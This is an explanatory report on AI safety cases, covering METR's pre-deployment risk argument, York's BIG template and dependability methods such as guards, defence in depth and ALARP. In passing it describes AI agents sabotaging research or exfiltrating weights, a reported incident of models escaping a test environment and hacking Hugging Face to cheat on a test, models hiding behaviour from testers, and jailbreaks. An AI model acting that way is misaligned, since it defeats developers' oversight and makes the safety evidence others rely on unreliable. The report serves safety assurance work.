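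A general-purpose model's environment is sometimes known. The large AI companies run their own chatbots and coding agents, so they are application developers too. They can observe how people use these products and could carry out steps 1 to 5 for them, though the range of uses would make the work enormous.

### Harm before release

Regulators and customers usually encounter a model when its developer releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this can be too late. Developers use their own models as agents, often to do AI research. Such an agent could sabotage that research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training. Testing just before release would not prevent any of it. METR compares developing AI to working on dangerous pathogens, where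 governments require strict security long before anyone has a product to sell.

According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They stole no customer data. In the position paper of October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby consider existential threats from AI remote. This incident was far from an existential threat, but it showed that models can already get out of a company's control without any malicious user.

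An engineer could answer that the incident supports the systems view. The test environment was itself a system meant partly to contain the models, and it failed to contain them. On this reading, a model used inside its developer already has an environment, made up of the company's networks, staff and security measures, and somebody should have analysed the hazards there. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case asked for this kind of analysis. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case covered "internal deployment" but did not say in detail which teams would use the model or for what.

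METR has moved in a similar direction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR judges that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release. An engineer would call a company, with its agents and safeguards, a system in an environment.

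The definition of safety as a system property therefore survives these objections, but they weaken Bloomfield and Rushby's practical advice to concentrate on the application. By the time a hospital begins its hazard analysis, the model may already have caused harm somewhere else. The developer has to assess the model earlier, in whatever setting it is in at the time.

### How far the York researchers agree

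Habli and colleagues at York, whose BIG argument includes a module for general-purpose models within a wider safety case, take a position between the two camps. They start close to Bloomfield and Rushby's view. In discussing Google DeepMind's threshold for helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, they insist that the model cannot produce harm on its own, because the non-expert must also have hostile intentions and the resources to act on what the model provides. They add that descriptions of dangerous capabilities often mix facts about a model with assumptions about society, and that a structured argument should separate them.

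In their conclusion, however, they write that some of the things frontier models can do are worrying in any setting. A model might, for example, conceal from testers how it really behaves, or weaken people's ability to oversee it. They do not want to label these behaviours safe or unsafe. They say developers should ensure, with high confidence, that models do not exhibit them, and should assess the safety risk as soon as they know where the model will be used.

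The examples make the two statements easier to reconcile. Knowledge of pathogens becomes dangerous when a person applies it, whereas a model that behaves differently when it detects a test makes the test results unreliable for every safety case that cites them. A hospital that relied on those results would be misled even if its own hazard analysis were perfect. Engineers can therefore object to such behaviour without knowing the application.

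The York researchers concede that developers should rule out certain behaviours before anyone has chosen a use for the model, which is much of what frontier AI safety researchers ask for. But they reserve the word "safe" for systems in a known context, so they would not let a developer call a model safe because it had passed checks for those behaviours.

A later paper from York, by Feakins and colleagues including Habli, puts more emphasis on the development stage. Its example centres on the claim that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", which names no particular application. The controls on weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment begin during development and continue after deployment, so most of the early work would fall to the model's developer.

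## How does the BIG argument build a safety case for a whole AI system?

The BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", is a safety case template by Habli and colleagues. They designed it to include both early checks on a model and claims about the whole system in its setting, since a safety case needs both in the York researchers' view. Its four modules cover ethics, the wider system, models built for a single purpose and general-purpose models.

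"The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases", published in March 2025, responds to what it describes as fragmented research on AI safety. Some studies examined how robust a pedestrian detector was, others whether a doctor is liable when a diagnostic tool is wrong, and others whether a chatbot could help make bioweapons. Little of this work explained how to combine such pieces into one argument for a real product.

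In the announcement from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025), Ibrahim Habli called the BIG argument an "actionable position paper" and a first step. This is more accurate than the Centre's description of it as a "sustainable, scalable and practical solution". Three of the four modules condense methods that York researchers had developed over several years, but the general-purpose module is new and much less detailed.

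### What the three words require

"Balanced" means treating safety as one ethical principle among several. Developers have to explain how reducing a risk would affect privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives, and discuss this with the people affected or their representatives. For example, a hospital might make an AI tool safer by recording everything patients say near it, but the loss of privacy could be out of proportion to the gain in safety.

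"Integrated" means that the ethical, social and technical claims refer to one another. A reviewer should be able to trace a possible harm to the engineering decision that addresses it. Technical findings can also affect the ethical and social claims. For example, a limit that developers discover in a tool may force doctors to reconsider how they use it.

"Grounded" means tying evidence about AI to ordinary safety engineering. Developers can measure a dataset's completeness or a model's robustness in many ways, but Habli and colleagues argue that these measurements matter for safety only when developers connect them to hazards and safety requirements. Their idea of grounding also includes a "just" safety culture, a safety science term for one in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of unfair blame.

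### How the modules connect

The ethics argument is at the top of the BIG argument, and one or more system safety arguments support it. An aviation safety case, for example, might need one system argument for ground equipment and another for aircraft equipment. Each system argument rests on one or more model arguments, which can be purpose-specific or general-purpose. The two kinds of model argument can be linked, because developers often build a purpose-specific model on top of a general-purpose one.

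The hospital's tool for summarising patients' notes would need all four modules. In the ethics argument, the hospital would claim that patients and staff share the benefits and risks fairly. The system argument would deal with hazards such as a summary that leaves out an allergy. If the tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, looking up passages in a patient's record and passing them to the language model, the purpose-specific argument could justify that step. The general-purpose argument would cover the capabilities of the language model itself.

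### The ethics argument

The top module comes from PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance), a template that Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) present in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They adapted four principles from medical ethics: a system should benefit people, not cause them unjustified harm, respect their autonomy and be just. They call a system's use ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object to it in the intended setting. They acknowledge that this is a higher threshold than much proposed regulation sets.

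Justice ranks above the other three principles in the template. Its main claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are distributed equitably across everyone affected. To support this claim, developers first argue separately that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict autonomy. They then consider all three together and justify the trade-offs. Here they must show that no group bears risks without any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. For example, residents of a district that robo-taxis drive through but do not serve could bear risks without benefiting.

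A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four. Developers must explain how they built the system, including why they chose the training data. They must also show that the system's explanations suit the people who receive them. For this, Habli and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, which are to give enough information, be truthful, keep to the point and be clear.

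Safety belongs mainly under the principle of avoiding harm, but it also depends on the other principles. For example, many safety cases rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. If the system's design leaves that person with little real power to disagree, the safety argument loses that protection.

### The system safety argument

The second module draws on SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), an eight-stage method. Its top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". Developers argue that the system is safe within its defined operating context and stays safe when it leaves that context. For example, developers of a self-driving car meant only for dry roads would have to say what the car does if it snows unexpectedly.

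The module then moves from hazards to safety requirements in much the same way as Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps. As the design becomes more detailed, engineers break the requirements down further and show that the detailed versions still control the hazards.

One of the examples is a satellite that carries a neural network to spot wildfires and alert a ground station. The emergency services might miss a fire, or they might send crews to a fire that does not exist and have too few left for a real one. To control the risk of missing fires, the alert service must:

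- locate a fire to within 200 metres;
- report it within three hours of its start;
- identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures.

The service must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. This limit conflicts with the need to detect fires, since a more sensitive detector will usually find more fires but also raise more false alarms.

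An incomplete list of hazards would weaken every part of the safety case below it, so developers attach a separate argument explaining how they generated, reviewed and updated the list, and why a reader should trust it.

The module also covers protections outside the model. For example, engineers can fit a drone with a monitor that blocks unexpectedly large commands from the AI that stabilises it, and the AI may then need less demanding assurance. An image classifier is harder to monitor because, while it is running, there is no correct answer to compare with its output.

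People are also part of the system. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care nurses who should have a written prescription before giving a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may give a verbal order and write the prescription later. An AI tool that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the official procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

SACE has limits that affect BIG. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which adapts SACE to trains at the concept stage, describes SACE as a method for complex but known domains. A general assistant has no such domain. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), SACE encourages developers to test many scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how.

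### The purpose-specific model argument

The third module covers models with a single job and follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For a car's pedestrian detector, they run roughly as follows:

1. Scoping: Engineers decide which of the car's safety requirements the detector must satisfy. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. The requirement can be less strict if another component provides a backup.
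2. Safety requirements: They translate this into something measurable. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, so they might require every box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would hold the whole person.
3. Data management: They justify the data for training and testing as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Model learning: They train the model and test it during development.
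5. Model verification: They check the trained model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. Model deployment: They install the model in the car's software and test the two together.

A failure at one stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses people at dusk, the engineers may need more data, a different model or a new requirement.

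Verification requires more than a single accuracy score. Habli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gradually added haze, blur and changes in contrast to the test images for six image classifiers. All six became less accurate, but at different rates, and the best classifier in light haze was not the best in heavier haze. An engineer who compared only the scores on clear images might therefore choose the wrong classifier for a foggy road.

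The AMLAS process involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking component, lists 34 items of safety evidence from the process.

The module's top claim is that the model "satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". AMLAS takes those requirements as given. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in the argument and rely on the system's safety case to justify it. If a requirement is wrong or missing, as with the 737 MAX, a model can meet every requirement it was given and still be dangerous.

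### From a clinical hazard to a training loss

Habli and colleagues trace the connection between a hazard and a model most fully in their sepsis example. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system in the example recommends doses. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward over time.

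The hazard is a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. A rapid decrease can make a patient's blood pressure fall dangerously, and a rapid increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers counted a change as large if consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done for the same 2,160 patient cases.

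| Who or what chose the doses | Largest change 0.75 or less | Largest change above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2,100 (97%) | 60 (3%) |
| Original learned policy | 1,404 (65%) | 756 (35%) |
| Modified learned policy | 1,990 (92%) | 170 (8%) |

The original policy would have made large changes more than twelve times as often as the clinicians. Following the model learning stage of AMLAS, the researchers changed two things and retrained the model. They replaced one of its 48 inputs, the time step, with the relative change in dose. They also changed the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified notation, the new loss is:

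L = E[(T − Q)²] + λ₁ · max(|Q| − K, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Q is the model's estimate of how good a given dose is for a patient in a given condition. T is a target for that estimate, so the first term penalises inaccurate estimates on average (E). The second term penalises estimates that go beyond a limit, K. Both terms were in the original loss.

The third term is new. V is the difference between the dose the model recommends and the previous dose. If the two doses differ by 0.5, the term is zero. If they differ by 1.0, it adds 0.25 times λ₂ to the loss, and larger differences add more. The term turns the clinical hazard into a penalty during training, and a reviewer can trace the 0.75 figure back to the harm it is meant to prevent.

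The result is encouraging but is not a safety case. The modified policy still recommends large changes nearly three times as often as clinicians make them. AMLAS advises engineers to state the level of risk they will accept and suggests current performance as one possible benchmark, which the modified policy would fail. The example sets no target and only describes 8% as much closer to the clinicians' behaviour. The figures also measure recommendations for past cases, not patient outcomes.

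A penalty also makes large changes rarer without ruling them out. A hard limit outside the model, like the drone's monitor, could block the remaining 170. But clinicians themselves made large changes in 60 cases, perhaps with good reason, so a hard limit might block a dose that a patient needs. The hospital could instead set the tool to require a doctor's confirmation for any large change. Choosing between these options would take clinical, technical and ethical judgement, which Habli and colleagues designed BIG to combine.

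### The general-purpose model argument

For the fourth module, Habli and colleagues took the four types of argument from Clymer and colleagues (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to AI advisers) and rearranged them in GSN. The reasoning runs as follows, with "GPAI" standing for general-purpose AI:

- Top claim: "GPAI capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes."
  - Context: A definition of "unacceptable outcomes".
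  - Strategy: Consider each capability, and argue one of the two claims below.
    - Claim: The capability is unable to cause unacceptable outcomes.
    - Claim: One or more controls reduce the risk of such outcomes.
      - Possible control: The model behaves in a trustworthy way by design.
      - Possible control: Credible AI advisers oversee the model.
      - Context: A definition of "credible AI advisers".

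Suppose a developer applies this to a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. If the model fails every relevant test, the developer can argue inability. If it passes some, the developer needs controls and evidence that they work. That evidence would come mostly from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming.

The paper's one example for this module is a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes. The institutes tested the model's biological, cyber and software development capabilities, and its safeguards. The American institute found that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, could make it assist with potentially harmful requests. Habli and colleagues reply that a model's own safeguards are only one of several protections that society needs. But they do not fill in the template with these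 results, so the example shows what the evidence looks like but not how it would support the top claim. If anything, the jailbreaks count against the claim that the model's safeguards control the risk.

### Is the general-purpose module more than new notation?

Most of the module's reasoning comes from Clymer and colleagues, and some of the apparent additions are small. For example, Clymer and colleagues had already told developers to turn "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out. The GSN version gives the definition of catastrophe a fixed place in the diagram, where a reviewer will notice if it is missing.

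The wider scope of that definition is a larger change. Clymer and colleagues define the outcome to avoid as a catastrophe, while "unacceptable outcomes" could include lesser harms that the people affected refuse to tolerate. Because the module sits under the ethics argument, the safety case also has a place to record what those people think.

The new arrangement also makes it easy to argue differently about each capability. A developer could claim that a model is unable to help with bioweapons but needs controls against cyberattacks. However, considering capabilities one at a time could miss dangers that arise when a model combines them. Habli and colleagues do not discuss this problem when they describe the pattern, whereas Clymer and colleagues end their method by examining what subsystems might do together.

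Treating trustworthy behaviour as a kind of control obscures the different ways the two fail, which is why Clymer and colleagues keep them apart. If training has not produced the intended behaviour, a developer who relied on that behaviour has no protection left, whereas an outside monitor might still catch the problem.

The general-purpose module's biggest weakness is its connection to the rest of the safety case. In the purpose-specific module, the top claim refers to requirements that engineers derived from the system's hazards, using the scoping stage of AMLAS. The general-purpose module's top claim refers to neither requirements nor an environment. The missing allergy in the hospital example is a failure, not a dangerous capability, so the hospital would have to deal with it in the purpose-specific module. But AMLAS would then call for evidence about how the developer selected the training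 data and trained the model, which a hospital buying access to a commercial language model is unlikely to have. That evidence would have to come through the optional link between the two model arguments, and Habli and colleagues say little about how.

So the module gives frontier AI arguments a useful place within a larger safety case, but does not yet provide a method for connecting them to it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the work is at an early stage and that such templates had yet to receive independent scrutiny. A year later, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, criticised the foundations of the frontier safety cases derived from Clymer and colleagues' work. This module rests on the same foundations.

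### How trade-offs get settled

The ALARP principle gives engineers a test for when to stop reducing a risk. PRAISE has no equivalent for conflicts between safety and other values. Habli and colleagues suggest "reflective equilibrium", a method they associate with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until the two agree.

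The difficulty shows in Habli and colleagues' example of a robot that helps people with limited mobility to dress at home. The robot has to monitor its user, who may be partly undressed, and a support team can check that it is working properly. Closer monitoring might prevent an injury but would intrude further on the user's privacy. They point to a method for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into precise rules, and to software tools for encoding them. Precise rules can make a conflict between privacy and safety easier to find, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

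Porter and colleagues intend PRAISE as a framework to support human judgement, not as an algorithm or a form to complete mechanically. Their template fixes the main structure in advance, and they want the people affected to help complete and check each ethics case, which may lead to changes in the template. The completed template makes the decision and its reasons visible, so that others can challenge them. Because the framework relies on judgement, two groups could complete the same template for the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

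The ethics argument may omit some trade-offs. In the sepsis example, λ₂ determines how heavily training penalises sudden dose changes. A high value protects patients from dangerous jumps but makes the model less able to respond when a patient's condition changes quickly. Choosing the value is a decision about patients' interests, but it could look like a technical setting, and the example does not mention who chose it or how. A thorough ethics argument would have to include this choice.

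The justice claim is even harder to support for a general-purpose model. The hospital can name the people its tool affects and invite some of them to a meeting. The developer of the underlying model would have to consider everyone who might use any product built on it, and anyone those users might harm. No developer could show in detail that benefits and risks fall equitably across such a group. The claim is easier to support for one product at a time, which is how PRAISE was meant to be used, but then nobody may be responsible for whether the model's overall effects are fair.

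### Mostly narrow examples, and a call for more

Habli and colleagues give eight worked examples, and only the evaluation of Claude concerns a general-purpose model. The other seven, which include the dressing robot, the wildfire satellite and the sepsis system, concern narrower systems. The imbalance partly reflects the research available. Industry standards and guidelines had prompted most of the earlier studies, and a narrow focus lets researchers collect stronger and more detailed evidence. The methods also favour narrow systems. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, so it doesn't quite fit even the sepsis system, which uses reinforcement learning.

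The examples also never take a single system through every applicable module, from the justice claim down to the evidence about a model. The sepsis example comes closest, but it does not analyze who benefits and who bears the risk. The lack of a complete example is a serious gap in a proposal about how the whole safety argument fits together.

Habli and colleagues end by calling for case studies of actual AI systems in many fields, to build a body of credible, peer-reviewed knowledge. They also concede that designing for safety from the start, a basic aim of traditional engineering, may be among the hardest to achieve for frontier AI because of how companies develop it. They suggest applying this aim to the downstream uses of a model instead, which they consider one of the most fruitful areas for case studies.

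York researchers have since taken up parts of this programme. In April 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced funding to study how fully autonomous driving systems could use frontier AI safely. The centre's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) describes a symposium that October where over 100 people heard how companies and regulators are using York's guidance.

*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) is the closest follow-up to BIG. It is written for engineers who want to put a closed-source general-purpose model into a safety-critical system, such as a conversational assistant for a clinic or a tool that explains a self-driving car's decisions. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that companies can develop such models in ways that established assurance methods were not designed to handle. They start from BIG and set out open problems and the upstream and downstream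 questions that these engineers should consider. The case study in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, goes further into frontier risks, but Feakins and colleagues built it from other researchers' theoretical sketches, not from the records of a model in use.

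## What does dependability engineering ask of a component nobody fully understands?

A hospital that buys access to a commercial language model is unlikely to get the evidence about the model's training that the BIG argument would call for. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that such evidence would be enough anyway (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024, revised June 2025). They argue that a strong safety claim should rest only on components that engineers understand almost completely, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. They therefore recommend designing the rest of the system so that its safety depends on the network as little as possible.

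### Avoiding faults or tolerating them

In dependability engineering, a fault is something, such as a design mistake, that can put a system into a wrong internal state, which engineers call an error. If nothing corrects the error, the system may fail, meaning it departs from its specified or expected behaviour.

Engineers can intervene at each point. They can avoid faults by building components rigorously, or tolerate them by catching errors before they spread. They can also manage failures, for example by making sure a faulty train stops.

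Aircraft makers rely mainly on avoiding faults in their software. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, through training, and nobody can inspect the result in enough detail. They turn instead to fault tolerance, which they call the dependability perspective, and contrast it with the "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers seek assurance for the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning and built-in safeguards.

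Most projects fall between the two, depending on how much their safety cases rely on the AI behaving well. Of the four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, the control argument is closest to the dependability perspective. Engineers used similar methods before modern AI, when they had to put commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems.

### What a clean test record can show

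If engineers cannot understand a component, testing it until they trust it is difficult because it would take so many tests.

Suppose a component has the same chance, p, of failing each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The upper bound on p therefore comes from the equation:

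(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 uses without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses. The same rule works for hours of operation.

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be about one per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take roughly 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

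Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point with a more lenient rule. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. By that rule, testers would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years.

Aircraft makers can certify their software because they have also examined its design and construction, and have reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. If this work makes them 95% confident that there are none, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is about 96%, even on the least favourable assumption about the remaining 5%.

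The makers also don't need to be confident about the aircraft's whole lifetime on the first day. If the first few aircraft will fly for a total of 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin. That year's experience then supports a claim about the next, when more aircraft will be flying. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, criticises this method where it rests on tests and experience alone, but accepts it where engineers had good grounds for confidence beforehand. He also points out that the earliest passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and that experience only lowers the estimate of it.

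Engineers cannot easily use this method for a neural network because they have no comparable way of examining the design to establish the initial 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing might suffice for uses of AI that need only modest reliability. The testers would have to draw cases at random from realistic use and judge every result correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby say the usual AI benchmarks do not meet these conditions.

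### Does heavy use change the calculation?

A popular chatbot can accumulate experience much faster than an aircraft. If it answered a billion requests a day, three days without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion requests.

However, heavy use increases exposure as fast as it adds evidence. After n requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n per request. Over the next n requests, that bound allows an average of three failures, whether n is a thousand or three billion. Three failures might be tolerable if each only produced a clumsy summary, but not if each could kill thousands of people. The public would also bear that risk while the evidence accumulated.

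The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. Doctors may never discover that a summary left out an allergy, and a person who gets help with a weapon will not report it. The requests are also not independent, since attackers share prompts that work. Future requests may differ from past ones as people find new uses for the model. If the developer updates the model, much of the earlier record describes a different component.

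Finding and fixing failures helps less when there are very many rare ones. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from Koopman:

| | Few, more frequent faults | Many, very rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chance that a given fault causes a failure in one use | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
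| Share of faults seen after a billion uses | Nearly all | About 1% |

In the first case, developers who fix every fault they see will remove almost all the danger. In the second, they will fix about a thousand faults and barely change the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby expect serious failures of language models to follow the second pattern, though their numbers are only illustrative.

Extensive use provides more evidence about minor problems, which can warn of major ones. For example, the makers of a self-driving car may want it to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, they can investigate before it hits anyone. A hospital could similarly track how often doctors correct the AI's summaries. Such measurements help engineers maintain a system, but they cannot replace an understanding of the model.

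### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby look for ways to limit the damage a poorly understood component can do. The simplest is a guard, a strongly assured component that checks another component's output at run time and intervenes if a check fails.

Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. AI flies the aircraft, but a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. The safety case therefore does not depend on how well the AI flies inside the block.

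Nuclear engineers also simplify the problem by choosing what to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that these engineers define safe limits for a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow. A protection system can enforce those limits without detailed information about what is happening inside the reactor core.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. A guard can use ordinary physics to calculate whether a planned manoeuvre would hit someone, but only if it has an accurate picture of the road. The car usually gets that picture from AI. If the AI misses a pedestrian, a guard using the same picture will miss them too.

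Engineers could give the guard its own radar and let it apply the brakes, much as Winther and Fredriksen suggest. They could assure such a simple device, but braking does not prevent every kind of accident, and frequent false alarms would make the car unpleasant or even dangerous. A guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but it would need AI, so engineers could no longer assure it as strongly. Sometimes designers can avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need to recognise cyclists.

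### Diversity and defence in depth

When engineers cannot build a strongly assured guard, they may combine several imperfect components. They make the components diverse, for example by using different designs and training data, hoping they will fail on different occasions.

If two such systems each fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 100 million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby call this simplistic because some situations are hard for any system and can make both fail together, which is called a common mode failure. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver knocked a pedestrian beneath a self-driving taxi, which dragged the pedestrian several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included such an event, so two systems with different training might both have mishandled it.

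Even a small overlap matters. If one in ten of the first system's failures comes from a situation that also defeats the second, they will fail together once in 100,000 uses, a thousand times the rate given by the multiplication. To rule out an overlap by testing, engineers would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure, which brings back the original problem.

Combining components can also create new faults. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing the victim's classification between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted the victim's path.

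Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diversity, because it usually makes systems more reliable even when nobody can say by how much. They suggest using it as one layer of a larger design, an approach called defence in depth. A nuclear power station typically has three such layers:

- The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely in normal operation.
- The limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, but keeps it running.
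- The shutdown system stops the reactor if a safety limit is breached.

The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to the highest standard. The other two reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

A self-driving car could have a similar arrangement. Suppose the main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second AI, designed for caution, could change lanes earlier. Engineers need only modest confidence in this second AI because the car still has the emergency system as a backup.

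Designers also have to decide what the layers must withstand. For a reactor, this is a set of design basis events, such as the largest credible tsunami. The security equivalent is a design basis threat, which specifies who might attack and how. For a language model, the threat could be a skilled team with a thousand accounts and a month to find a way past the safeguards.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience within the design basis from resilience beyond it. Engineers can often achieve the first with spare components and fault tolerance. The second is much harder, because it concerns events that the designers dismissed as incredible or never imagined. Measures such as more varied equipment and larger reserves help with these events, but they may also raise costs and make the system worse at handling expected ones.

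### Tolerable risk and ALARP

None of these methods removes all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. The British approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

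HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. The regulator normally rules out an activity in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits. In the tolerable region, people may accept a risk for the sake of the benefits if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable region, the regulator does not usually require further action to reduce the risk.

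| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public, where the risk is imposed for society's benefit | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

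HSE treats these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. Most decisions therefore depend on ALARP. ONR, the nuclear regulator, applies the same framework, and HSE (2025) says it does not intend to change the principles.

*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, shows how the test can work in practice. The operator lists further measures that could reduce a risk and gives its reason for not taking each one. Inspectors may weigh a measure's cost against the deaths it would prevent, valuing each prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices.

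Suppose a measure is expected to save one life and costs £6.6 million, which is four times the benefit. For a risk just below the unacceptable limit, the operator would probably have to go ahead, because the guidance mentions a suggested multiple of up to ten. For a risk close to the broadly acceptable region, the operator could probably refuse. According to the guidance, nobody has settled how the multiple should rise between those points.

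### Does ALARP help when the harm is unbounded?

Feakins and colleagues consider a problem with applying this kind of reasoning to frontier AI. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, would seem infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk could still deploy the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

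But ALARP gives no stopping point for an infinite harm. Any measure that made the catastrophe slightly less likely would have an infinite benefit, so no cost could be disproportionate.

Even a finite value leads to extreme results. At £1.65 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth about £13,000 trillion. A measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £13 billion, and with a multiple of ten the developer might have to spend £130 billion on it. HSE did not intend its figure for such a calculation, but the example shows that a developer could not easily use ALARP to justify a decision to stop reducing risk.

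A more basic objection is that ALARP cannot justify an unacceptable risk. According to the guidance for chemical sites, an operator must reduce such a risk almost regardless of cost. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, "however small the likelihood". Feakins and colleagues do not discuss this upper limit when they make their suggestion, but a developer would have to show that the risk was below the limit before relying on ALARP.

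The guidance for chemical sites assumes that the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Scaling the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths in this way suggests that the limit for 1,000 deaths might be roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case sets a limit a hundred times stricter for 1,000 deaths, at 1 in 10 million a year. Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% for a catastrophe would be a hundred times looser than the scaled limit if it covered a year of deployment.

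For the death of everyone on Earth, the same rule gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, so this figure is a comparison rather than a standard. Still, no amount of testing could show that the risk is below that limit.

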